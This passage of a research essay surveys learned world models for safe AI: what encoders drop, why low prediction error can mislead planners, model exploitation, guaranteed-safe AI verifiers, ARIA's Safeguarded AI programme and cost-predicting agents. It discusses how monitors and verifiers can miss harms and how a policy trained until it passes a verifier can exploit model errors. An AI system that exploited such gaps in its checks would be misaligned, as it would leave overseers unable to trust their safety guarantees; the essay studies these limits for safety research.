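where $x_t$ is the state, $a_t$ the action, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe the dynamics. Along some directions in the space of states, deviations die out without any control. Along the unstable directions they grow. A controller that reads only latent states can stabilise the system if and only if those latent states reveal, over time, every direction in which deviations don't die out. Yet for some systems and datasets, an encoder that drops all of these directions minimises both the prediction loss and the regulariser.

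A system with two numbers shows how this can happen:

$$u_{t+1} = 1.2\,u_t + a_t \qquad\qquad s_{t+1} = 0.5\,s_t + a_t$$

Suppose the encoder records only $s$. The model can then predict its next latent state perfectly from $s$ and the action, so the prediction loss is zero. The regulariser, SIGReg, pushes the latent states towards a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If $s$ is normally distributed in the training data, the encoder can satisfy SIGReg by rescaling it. With no action, a deviation of 0.01 in $u$ grows to 2.4 in 30 steps, but the latent state does not change.

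To fix this, Toso and colleagues use *inverse dynamics*. They train another network to infer the whole sequence of actions from the first and last latent states, and use its errors to adjust the encoder. Suppose $s$ and $u$ both start at 0, and the controller applies an action of 1 followed by one of −0.5. Then $s$ goes to 1 and back to 0, while $u$ ends at 0.7. An encoder that records only $s$ can't distinguish these two actions from doing nothing, so the new loss penalises it. They prove that if the network recovers the actions exactly, and the data contain varied enough actions, the encoder must have kept every direction that the actions can reach within the sequence.

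They then trained models on camera images and joint readings from simulated robots. In CartPole, they derived a simple feedback controller from a linear approximation of the learned dynamics near the upright position. The controller never succeeded with the models that used SIGReg, but succeeded in all ten trials with inverse dynamics. In a walking task, a planner moved the robot an average of 0.06 m and 0.66 m with two SIGReg models, 9.15 m with inverse dynamics, and 14.43 m with the true simulator.

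However, two planners that searched over action sequences balanced the pole in at least 90% of trials even with the SIGReg models. Those encoders must have kept some information about the falling pole, although the learned dynamics were too inaccurate for the linear controller. The proof, like the results on value equivalence, shows only what an encoder can drop without penalty.

Inverse dynamics training also preserves information only about what the robot's actions affect. In the maze study, the ordinary world model had learned to infer actions, but its latent state still didn't represent the obstacle.

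Training for reconstruction and training for latent prediction tend to lose different information. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) built artificial observations from two numbers that responded to actions and 100 that were random noise. An encoder trained to reconstruct the observations recovered the first two numbers accurately only when its latent state was nearly as large as the observation. An encoder trained with a contrastive loss on successive latent states kept those two numbers and lost almost everything else. With both losses and a latent state of 100 numbers, the encoder reconstructed observations nearly as well as with reconstruction alone, and its next latent state was almost 50 times easier to predict. The combination is promising for safety because hazards can be small, like the vial, or unpredictable, like a patient stepping out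 of a doorway. But an object that is both small and unpredictable could still get little weight from either loss.

### Low prediction error and poor choices

A model that keeps the right facts can still predict them badly where it matters. Lambert and colleagues found that a model's accuracy was only loosely related to the reward a planner earned with it. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to locate the fault. It tests five families of model on four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into position (PushT), moving between two rooms (TwoRoom), positioning a jointed arm (Reacher), and moving a cube (Cube). Four of the families predict latent states, two of them using a frozen, pretrained image encoder, and the fifth is DreamerV3.

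From a single starting state, they ran 300 different action sequences in the simulator and ranked the outcomes in three ways: by the true physical distance from the goal, by the distance between the goal's latent state and the encoding of the real outcome, and by the same latent distance for the outcome the model had predicted. Comparing the rankings separates three kinds of failure:

- **Representation.** If encodings of the real outcomes give the wrong order, the fault lies in the encoder or in the use of latent distance, because this ranking involves no prediction.
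- **Dynamics.** If encodings of the real outcomes give the right order and the predicted outcomes don't, the predictions are at fault.
- **Decision.** If the predicted outcomes give the right order and the agent still fails, the fault lies in how the planner searches or scores plans.

For LeWorldModel, the latent-prediction model studied most closely, predicted outcomes had a rank correlation with the true order of only 0.193 on PushT and 0.464 on Reacher. With encodings of the real outcomes, the correlations rose to 0.631 and 0.975, so the dynamics caused much of the error. On Cube, the correlation was close to zero in all five families even with encodings of the real outcomes, so better predictions alone wouldn't have helped.

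Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, report a failure at the decision stage. On a navigation task designed to mislead planners, planning with the best score based on latent distance or value succeeded in 26.5% of trials, while planning through waypoints with a local controller succeeded in 79% to 93%.

Min and colleagues also explain why a low average error can hide a bad ranking. For action sequence $j$, let $d_j$ be the predicted latent state minus the encoding of the real outcome, and let $\bar d$ be the average of these differences over all $K$ sequences. The average squared error then splits exactly into two parts:

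$$\underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_j \|d_j\|^2}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\|\bar d\|^2}_{\text{centre}} \;+\; \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_j \|d_j - \bar d\|^2}_{\text{response}}$$

The first part is the *centre error*, which all the predictions share. The second is the *response error*, which concerns the differences between actions.

Suppose two actions would take the hospital robot 1 m and 3 m along a corridor, but the model predicts 7 m and 5 m. The centre error is $4^2 = 16$ and the response error is $2^2 = 4$. Removing the centre error gives predictions of 3 m and 1 m, which are much closer to the truth but in the wrong order. Removing the response error gives 5 m and 7 m, which are less accurate but show correctly which action takes the robot further.

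The researchers tested this on 256 new starting states per task with every model family except LeWorldModel, giving 16 model-task combinations. Centre error was the larger part of the total error in 14 of them. In six of those 14, removing only the response error led to better rankings and choices than removing only the centre error, even though it left more total error. Two of the six involved DreamerV3, the only model in the study trained to reconstruct images. Removing only the centre error was not clearly better in any of the 16. But it was better on two tasks in a separate test on LeWorldModel, so neither kind of error always matters more.

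Training on squared error can even make a model underestimate the effects of actions. After further training on PushT, the differences LeWorldModel predicted between the outcomes of different actions 20 steps ahead shrank from 0.71 to 0.25 of their true size, and their direction did not clearly improve. A small difference in the wrong direction adds less squared error than a large one, so shrinking the differences lowered the error. A safety monitor using such a model would predict similar outcomes for a dangerous action and a safe one.

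Changing the training objective hasn't yet solved the problem. Min and colleagues compared six objectives in 72 training runs. Some predicted the differences between actions more accurately, but none of those they tested in planning clearly raised the success rate above that of ordinary squared-error training. On Reacher, for instance, one objective reduced response error by 8%, while the success rate changed by −2.3 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from −8.1 to 3.5.

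### Model exploitation

When a planner uses a model to choose actions, the model's errors are worse than an ordinary accuracy test would show. A plan can have a high predicted return because it is good or because the model overestimates it, and a planner that picks the highest prediction favours both kinds of plan. Favouring overestimated plans is called *model exploitation*.

Suppose 1,000 routes are each worth 0.5, and the model's prediction errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest prediction will average about 0.82. An inspector who checked routes at random would find no bias, but the planner chooses the route with the highest prediction, and the model would overestimate that route's value by about 0.32 on average.

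*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. For environments with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that almost every imperfect model is exploitable when the available policies vary continuously. The exceptions are models that rank all the policies exactly as the environment does, and cases where the model or the environment gives every policy the same value. Restricting the choice to nearly optimal policies doesn't remove the problem.

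The paper also gives a condition that rules out large reversals. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no two policies can be reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ in both the model and the environment as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}}$$

where $\delta$ is the model's largest error in the probability of any event at the next step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, ruling out reversals of more than one point out of a possible 100 requires $\delta$ to be below 0.0001, or a hundredth of a percentage point, for every state and action.

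The theorem applies however engineers train the model. The exception is a model that is properly value-equivalent for every policy, because it ranks all policies correctly even if it predicts impossible diagonal moves. A slightly inaccurate simulator can still rank policies wrongly. But no training method guarantees exact value equivalence either, so this exception isn't a practical argument for MuZero.

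The theorem also doesn't show that a planner will find the reversed policies, and some experiments suggest that exploitation can be mild. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns when an agent swung up a two-link pendulum, probably because the agent planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that every planner it tested overestimated its return by at least 2. Much of that overestimation came from how the value network had been trained, and a planner that searched more precisely for high predictions overestimated its return no more than one that sampled plans.

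### Claims based on visual quality

Yu and colleagues propose measuring exploitation by the *exploitability gap*, which is the return the model predicts for a policy optimised inside it minus the return that policy actually earns. They surveyed roughly forty works that use world models to train or evaluate policies, execute generated plans, or produce training data. Essentially none reported this gap, and only about a dozen tested whether the model ranked a fixed set of policies correctly.

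The most common evidence was similarity to recorded images and the final success of a trained policy. Final success also depends on the training algorithm, the reward predictor and the choice of data, so it is weak evidence about the model itself. In many of these papers, visual quality is therefore the only direct evidence about the model, even though the claim is that the model helps an agent decide. Yu and colleagues based their counts on the main metrics in each paper and didn't audit every appendix. They also cite two benchmarks that measured both visual quality and usefulness. In WorldArena, the models with the best video weren't the most useful, and in RoboWM-Bench, video quality didn't reliably predict whether a robot could carry out what the video showed.

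*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina et al., 2026) measured the link between prediction accuracy and decision quality for individual decisions. A simulated robot had to push a block towards a target, and a video model predicted the result of each possible push. The paper scored each choice by its *regret*, where 0 is the best available action and 1 is the average for a random one. Among the decisions made with any one model, regret was almost unrelated to how closely the predicted video matched the real outcome pixel by pixel (a correlation of about −0.03). Across all models, the 22% of decisions with the closest match had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest.

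### Whether errors are easier to find in a video

Supporters of accuracy training can reply that people can at least check a wrong video. If a model predicts an empty corridor and the robot's camera then records a drip stand, comparing the two reveals the error. MuZero's output contains nothing about the stand to compare with the footage. Some errors are visible even without the real footage. *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026) shows a predicted video in which an object disappears while a robot arm is carrying it, then reappears in the basket. The final frame looks right, but anyone who watched the whole video would notice the error.

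The reply is correct about what can be checked, but much depends on how people check it. Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, took imagined sequences of 60 steps from models of Atari games and ran the same actions in the real games. A separate network read rewards and game endings from the frames, which gave a predicted return for each sequence. The researchers then replaced some of the imagined frames with real ones to find out which frames had caused the errors in the return. These are the median results for 44 combinations of model and game:

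| Frames replaced (the same number each time) | Share of the return error removed |
|---|---|
| Around rewards and game endings | 70% |
| Chosen at random | 17% |
| With the largest pixel error | 15% |

Pixel error was no better than chance at finding the frames that mattered. Frames around rewards and endings had 0.85 times the pixel error of other frames. An inspector who reviewed the worst-looking frames first would have missed most of the important mistakes.

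Liu and Tang did find the mistakes, though, because a video can be searched for specific events. Engineers could train a similar detector for broken vials and compare predicted breakages with real ones, even if the reward ignores vials. For events that carry reward, they can check MuZero's predictions directly, without video. Training for accuracy therefore has an advantage for events that the reward ignores, provided somebody thinks to look for them and the model draws them.

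More realistic video can help or hinder this kind of check. When Liu and Tang replaced a model that averages over possible futures with a diffusion model, which samples one, the share of rewards that appeared at the right moment in the game Freeway rose from 9% to 94%. But when several futures are possible, a sampled video may differ from what happened without being wrong. To test such a model on rare breakages, an inspector would have to compare how often they occur in many videos with how often they occur in many real runs.

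All these checks need a real outcome, which an overseer doesn't yet have when deciding whether to approve a plan. A convincing video of the plan is weak evidence. A record of how well the model predicted similar actions is better evidence, and Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues turned this idea into a test. Their certificate takes the chosen action's predicted advantage over each alternative and subtracts a margin that grows with the model's error on held-out data and with how rarely those actions appear in the training data. Decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest.

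When only 0.5% of the training clips departed from the robot's default action, 4% of decisions passed the test, so an overseer would often have no answer about unusual actions. The test also measures regret only on the stated task, so a plan that crushes the vial on the floor can pass if the task score ignores the vial.

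## Could a guaranteed-safe design rely on such a model?

Before they let an AI system act, some researchers want a mathematical proof that it is very unlikely to cause harm, not just a good record of predictions. Such a proof usually needs a world model to show what the system's actions would do. A model trained on reward alone is poorly suited to this, because a safety specification may mention things the model doesn't predict. In principle, it could still support a proof if it gave the right probability of harm for every policy the proof has to cover. But this condition is hard to meet and even harder to check, and engineers would have to meet it again whenever people changed their definition of harm.

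### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts. The world model predicts how the AI's outputs will affect the world, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* is a program that uses the world model to check the AI against the specification, and it produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. For the hospital robot, the specification might require the chance of hitting a patient during a day's deliveries to stay below one in a million. The world model would describe how the robot, the patients and the doors can move, and the verifier would calculate an upper limit on the chance of hitting a patient.

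Without a world model, the verifier could only check how the robot's outputs depend on its inputs. It might prove that the wheels always slow down when a certain pattern appears in the camera image, but it couldn't prove that the robot never hits anyone.

In the formal version, a world model $m$ and a specification $\psi$ are functions:

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}\big(\Delta(O \times S)\big) \qquad\qquad \psi : \Pi \times M \to [0,1]$$

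The model takes a state from $S$ and an action from $A$, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. It returns a set because sometimes nobody knows the right probabilities. If a patient's behaviour is unpredictable, the model can include several distributions, and the verifier has to check them all. The specification scores a policy and a world model together on a scale from 0 to 1. The system qualifies if the verifier can show that this score lies in a permitted range.

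MuZero's model doesn't fit this definition because it never predicts an observation. The real robot chooses each action from a new camera image, so a verifier can't run the robot's policy inside a model that produces no images. The verifier could test a fixed sequence of actions, or a policy that reads only the model's latent states, but the robot driving down the corridor would use neither.

Dalrymple and colleagues don't require a complete model of the world, only one detailed enough for the specification and the setting. A more abstract model may make verification easier, though its predictions may be less accurate. The agent can also be opaque. The robot could plan with MuZero, and the verifier could check its behaviour against a separate model that people understand.

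Dalrymple and colleagues think it may be easier to make the world model understandable than the agent. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. They add that whether this holds in other domains is an empirical question.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded:

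| Level | What serves as the world model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned system that generates probabilistic causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to specific models made by people |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, possibly generated with machine learning, that human experts have fully audited |
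| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | Nothing, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

A task-trained model reaches Level 1 at best, and even that is generous, because a model such as MuZero simulates only what helps it predict reward, value and its own choices. Engineers can't write a rule such as "never hit a drip stand" in terms of a latent state that may not record drip stands.

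DreamerV3 is also at Level 1. Its decoder produces images, so engineers could train a detector to find drip stands in them and write the specification in terms of the detector's output. But the dynamics would still be a neural network that no expert can audit line by line. Training for accuracy therefore makes a specification easier to write but leaves the model at Level 1. A Level 2 or 3 model would have to be made of named variables and causal relations. An inspector could use the procedure of Richens and colleagues to recover a table of probabilities, which would be closer to Level 3 because experts could check each entry.

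The framework also requires the relevant aspects of the model to be "auditable or monitorable at run time", because, as Dalrymple and colleagues explain, a world model contains its designers' assumptions, which may hold only part of the time. MuZero might partly meet the monitoring option, since a monitor could compare its predicted rewards with the real ones while the robot works. But the monitor would miss a collision with a drip stand unless the collision also changed the reward.

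### When value equivalence would be enough

Value equivalence could nevertheless support a guarantee under one condition. Suppose the specification limits the probability that the robot breaks a vase within $n$ steps. Let the cost $c_t$ be 1 at the step where the first breakage happens and 0 at every other step. The expected total cost of a policy $\pi$ in the real environment $M$ is then the probability that the specification limits:

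$$C_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} c_t \;\middle|\; \pi\right] = P(\text{breakage within } n \text{ steps} \mid \pi)$$

This is a value function with a cost in place of the reward and no discounting. If a learned model gives the true value for every policy the verifier considers, any limit the verifier proves in the model also holds in reality. This holds even if nobody can read the model's states, or if the model predicts impossible diagonal moves like the one that Grimm and colleagues examined. If the model's value can be wrong by up to $\delta$, the real probability is at most the proven limit plus $\delta$.

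The guarantee therefore depends on the model preserving the right cost function for the right policies, not on it faithfully describing everything in the building. MuZero's ordinary training provides neither the right cost function nor the right policies.

One difficulty is that MuZero learns discounted values in Atari, and a discounted cost gives little weight to harm in the distant future. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a discounted cost of 0.001 means the chance of a breakage within 100 steps is at most 0.0027. For 1,000 steps, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 23, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Engineers would have to train the model on undiscounted costs over the whole period the guarantee covers.

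The requirement to cover every policy is harder to meet. If engineers keep training a robot until it passes the verifier, they may end up with a policy whose harm the model underestimates, which is a form of model exploitation. A model like MuZero's, which is accurate mainly near the current policy, can't prevent this.

Checking the condition by experiment would also take a very large number of runs. A building with 10 rooms and 4 possible actions in each has $4^{10}$, or about a million, policies that always take the same action in a given room. To show with 95% confidence that one policy causes harm in fewer than one run in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 runs without any harm. Testing each policy separately would take about three billion runs. With a readable model of the building, they could instead check the 40 combinations of room and action and calculate the risk of every policy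 from those. This is a practical reason to want a model whose individual predictions people can check, even if the guarantee depends only on the totals.

Some specifications don't take the form of an expected cost. Dalrymple and colleagues want to allow *counterfactual* conditions, which compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose 1% of patients fall when the robot is working, and 1% fall when it is switched off. If the same patients would fall in both cases, the robot causes no falls. If they are different patients, it causes falls in 1% of cases and prevents falls in another 1%. The expected number of falls is the same in both scenarios, whether the robot is on or off, so neither a value-equivalent model nor a simulator with correct ordinary probabilities can distinguish them. The verifier would need a causal model of why patients fall.

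### Revising the specification

Suppose the hospital later adds a rule that the robot must not roll over oxygen tubes. If an audited model already includes the tubes, engineers can write the new rule and run the verifier again. A value-equivalent model may not preserve the cost function that the new rule adds. The engineers would have to collect examples of robots rolling over tubes, retrain the encoder and the dynamics network on them, and re-establish the equivalence for every policy.

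An audited model might also leave out the tubes, and then it couldn't support the new rule either. But a person reading it could see that the tubes were missing. In a task-trained model, the gap can be invisible, as it was with the vase.

Frequent revision would also remove one of the framework's advantages. Dalrymple and colleagues expect verification to take less work over time, because people could check new AI systems against existing specifications with existing methods. But each new system brings new policies, and a value-equivalent model may be wrong about these even if the specification stays the same. Engineers could prepare by training the model on many possible cost functions from the start, but with enough of them, the model would have to learn the true environment.

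### Smaller models that people can't read

A model for checking agents should also take little compute to run, because a thorough check may need a very large number of simulations. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) examines how far engineers can shrink such a model without changing any result. The title refers to a thought experiment in which a brain in a vat receives signals from a computer and can't tell that it has no body. Similarly, a test environment for an AI only has to produce the right probabilities of outcomes for every sequence of actions. The paper calls these probabilities the *interface*. Many models can generate the same interface, so engineers can choose the one that suits their purpose.

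Matching an interface is stricter than matching the values of selected policies, because it makes no assumptions about which agent will use the model. But the interface covers only the outcomes that someone put into it. In one example, a robot handles a deck of 13 cards. It can move the top card to the back or shuffle the deck, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. A full model needs $13!$ states (about 6 billion), one for each order of the cards.

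Rosas and colleagues replace these with the numbers of red and black cards seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly $13^2 = 169$ states. These counts are enough for one pass through the deck. The colours then repeat in the same order, so an exact model would also have to store that order, but it would still need at most about 16,000 states.

The robot can't distinguish the small model from the full one, but the difference matters when someone writes a specification. If the specification forbids the robot from turning up the ace of spades, engineers can't check it with the small model, which doesn't record suits or numbers. Rosas and colleagues allow an outcome to include a reward signal as well as what the agent observes. Engineers could likewise add a signal for the ace, which a correct compression would then have to preserve. As with value equivalence, they would have to add it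 before compressing the model.

The simplest way to shrink a model is *bisimulation*, which merges states that behave identically. Two states can merge if every action gives the same probabilities of outcomes in both, and the same probabilities of moving to each merged group. This produces an ordinary model, but not always the smallest one. Rosas and colleagues show that engineers can often shrink the model further by using *quasi-probabilities*, which add up to 1 but can be negative.

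For example, suppose the floor in the hospital is dry or wet, and the robot's load is fixed or loose, so there are four possible conditions. A nurse reports the condition, and the robot then makes one manoeuvre. If it takes a corner fast, it skids with probability 0.1 on a dry floor and 0.9 on a wet one. If it brakes hard, it spills the load with probability 0.1 if the load is fixed and 0.9 if it is loose. No two conditions behave identically, so bisimulation can't merge any of them. But engineers can delete "wet and loose", and represent it with a weight of 1 on "wet and fixed", 1 on "dry and loose", and −1 on "dry and fixed". The predictions for the deleted condition are still exact:

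$$P(\text{skid}) = 0.9 + 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.9 \qquad\qquad P(\text{spill}) = 0.1 + 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.9$$

Nobody can simulate this model by drawing a condition at random, because an event can't have a probability of −1. If someone asked which condition the corridor was in, the answer would have no ordinary meaning. Rosas and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability, in which the most compressed models are opaque and nobody can sample their trajectories.

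A verifier could still use such a model to calculate the exact probability of a spill. This model is hard to read because it is compressed, not because it contains errors, so a model can support a calculation of risk without revealing how the risk arises. But the calculation is only as accurate as the model, and people who can't inspect the model's states have to rely on testing its predictions.

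Other models in the paper sacrifice some efficiency to help people understand an agent. One groups all histories that lead to the same predictions about the future. It is the smallest model that an agent could keep up to date from its own experience, so it shows everything the agent could learn through its interface. Another kind runs backwards, which lets an inspector trace a bad outcome to its likely origins, but not every interface has such a model. The card example has none because the robot can shuffle, but it would have one if the robot could only move cards between the top and the back of the deck. Rosas and colleagues consider only models that reproduce the interface exactly, and leave approximate ones to future work.

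### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, supported some of that research through its Safeguarded AI programme, the main public attempt to build what Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). The aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits.

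Every proof in the plan would depend on the world models, so Dalrymple wanted teams of people to audit them. The models would be written in a language that both people and proof software could handle. The programme aimed for Levels 2 to 4, which excludes a black-box simulator. AI systems would help to write the models, for example by extracting equations from scientific papers. Dalrymple also mentioned learned latent representations, but as one way of processing measurements for a model, not as the model that people would trust.

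One example specification in the thesis limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. That is a counterfactual condition, like the one about patients falling. The plan also included software for writing new specifications when existing ones fell short, so its designers expected revisions.

In November 2025, the programme stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains that every leading AI model over the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and that many of the abilities the team would have developed now seemed likely to arrive anyway. The programme would instead broaden its tools for mathematical proof and auditing. Its leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect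 the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

In May 2026, the new programme director, Ammann, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann reports that £18 million meant for training specialised AI went to the tools instead, and judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

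The plan still includes world models, which people and AI systems will write together. Software will check whether incoming observations are consistent with them. Ammann expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people most need to audit these. For complex scientific models, such as climate or economic models, Ammann suggests that it may be necessary to check for consistency instead of correctness.

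The programme therefore still favours models that people can read, but it is starting with a field where such models are easier to write. A firewall's environment consists largely of software and messages with exact definitions, unlike a hospital corridor. Dalrymple and Ammann both attribute the change to the speed of AI progress, and Ammann also cites poorer prospects for international agreement, so the change isn't evidence that models of the physical world proved impossible.

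### Can anyone build an adequate model of the world?

Some critics think guaranteed-safe designs require too much of world models, however engineers build the models. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain software faults in the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but this proved nothing about the parachute, the terrain or a defective transistor. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed, with software accounting for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

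Dickson thinks biology is harder still. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered only 20 minutes, and the cell was unusually simple. The human body has about 36 trillion cells, and predicting what a new virus would do to it might require simulating years. The simulation would also need detailed measurements to start from. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

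One reader replied that you can prove something useful without simulating a whole body, such as that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens. This is a good answer for that task, which Dalrymple and colleagues propose. But they also describe a system that would use a model of how molecules cause disease to limit the risk of harmful uses for any given DNA sequence. Dickson's objection is much stronger against that proposal, because a list of known pathogens doesn't cover new ones.

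Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written before the new thesis, mainly replies that a model can be *sound* without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature does stay below 50, whatever its exact value. Such a model also doesn't need complete measurements of the starting conditions, because it can cover a range of them.

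Ammann also points to a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was hard to model, but a simplified model with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. This shows that a rough model can be useful, but not that it can support a guarantee, since the model had no certified limit on its error. Ammann suggests that a monitor could compare the model with the real ball and switch to a more cautious controller if they differed.

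A reader commenting on Ammann's reply called it "risible" to expect sound models that aren't *vacuous*, meaning so cautious that they permit nothing useful. The reader also thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless if the guarantee was real. Whether the first objection holds depends on the task. The second is weaker, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and a monitor can check whether it still seems to be.

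Suppose the hospital robot's model treats it as possible that a person will step out of any doorway at any moment and stop half a metre in front of the robot. If the robot brakes at 1 m/s², it can always stop in time if it passes doorways at 1 m/s or slower. That model is cautious but still useful. If the model also treats it as possible that people will run at the robot from any direction at any speed, no action is safe, including standing still.

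Human behaviour makes it hard to find a useful middle ground. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. That could work for walking speeds, but another reader of Ammann's reply asked how anyone would do the same for human psychology, to prove that an AI won't manipulate people. If the set included every possible response to a message, almost every message would count as unsafe. Choosing a smaller set would require a theory of persuasion that nobody has.

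Dalrymple and colleagues also reply, more generally, that a guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. If the model fails with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proven safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. This favours short guarantees that engineers renew often, which Ammann also recommends. Engineers would still have to find $\epsilon$, which is especially difficult for situations that have never occurred.

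Their other reply is that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that such reliability would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. The argument is plausible, and it resembles Richens and colleagues' theorem about competent agents. But the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can read, so its existence wouldn't show that people could write such a model or audit the AI's.

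In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects instead that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort studying specific threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a reasonable defence of a model that experts can read, but not of a task-trained model, whose assumptions about drip stands and vases are hidden in its encoder's weights.

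## Can one system keep both the performance and the means of checking it?

Engineers can keep much of an agent's performance and still check it for harms people listed in advance. They can train the agent to predict those harms as well as reward, use a second model to check its actions, have a language model write the world model as a readable program, or limit which decisions people rely on the model for. In simulations, agents that learned to predict listed harms caused over 90% less of them but earned 2% to 70% less reward. None of these approaches automatically covers a hazard that nobody listed, although a readable program makes such a gap easier to notice.

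### Predicting harm alongside reward

The simplest remedy for the vase problem is to include vases in the training signal from the start. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) gives DreamerV3 a *cost* signal as well as a reward. In a car-racing game, for example, the cost is 1 at each step when a wheel skids and 0 otherwise. The agent still learns to reconstruct images, but its world model has an extra loss term for predicting cost. Another network estimates total future cost, just as a value network estimates total future reward.

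One version of SafeDreamer plans at every step. It simulates about 500 action sequences, each 15 steps long, and sets aside those whose predicted cost exceeds a limit. From the rest, it favours the sequences with the highest reward. If too few sequences meet the limit, it favours the lowest cost instead. Another version does no lookahead when it acts, and trains a policy inside the model on the goal

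$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J^{R}(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J^{C}(\pi) - b\big)$$

Here $J^R$ and $J^C$ are the policy's expected reward and cost in the model, and $b$ is the cost limit. The multiplier $\lambda$ grows while the policy's cost is above $b$. Suppose a shortcut adds 10 to the reward and 4 to the cost. With $\lambda = 1$, it changes the total by $10 - 4 = 6$, so the policy learns to take it. With $\lambda = 3$, it changes the total by $10 - 12 = -2$, so the policy learns to avoid it.

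On five tasks with camera images, the second version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier agent of similar design, with 94.3% less cost. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* applied the same idea to TD-MPC2. Its agent, SPOWL, has no decoder. The paper calls the model value-equivalent, but it keeps TD-MPC2's loss for predicting the next latent state, so it is a latent-prediction model. These are some of the results for both agents, next to the ordinary agents they were built on, which ignore cost:

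| Task | Reward, ordinary agent | Reward, with cost prediction | Cost, ordinary agent | Cost, with cost prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing (SafeDreamer) | 775 | 763 | 580 | 0.04 |
| Racetrack with barriers (SafeDreamer) | 32.2 | 25.3 | 56.4 | 0.43 |
| Reaching goals (SPOWL) | 27.5 | 26.9 | 52.3 | 1.5 |
| Reaching goals, more obstacles (SPOWL) | 27.4 | 13.7 | 179.0 | 4.8 |
| Pressing buttons among moving obstacles (SPOWL) | 33.4 | 10.0 | 103.3 | 5.4 |

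The agents lost little reward on the easier tasks and over two-thirds of it on the buttons task. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because the ordinary agent can earn reward by driving through obstacles. The experiments don't show how much a perfectly safe agent could have earned.

The agents also learned about harm by causing it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a hospital. On the first goal-reaching task, SPOWL's cost averaged 0.0133 per step over 5 million training steps, or about 66,000 units in total.

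The two papers report different results on whether a decoder helps. When Huang and colleagues removed the reconstruction loss, SafeDreamer's cost no longer fell. Adding a decoder to SPOWL brought no safety benefit and clearly reduced its reward. MuZero's decoder had no consistent effect on play. The two papers' results probably differ because SafeDreamer had to find obstacles in images, while SPOWL received sensor readings that already gave the distance to them.

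Even for listed hazards, limiting average cost, as both agents do, can also hide rare but severe harm. Huang and colleagues combined all the hazards in a task into a single cost, so a low total doesn't show which kind of harm remains.

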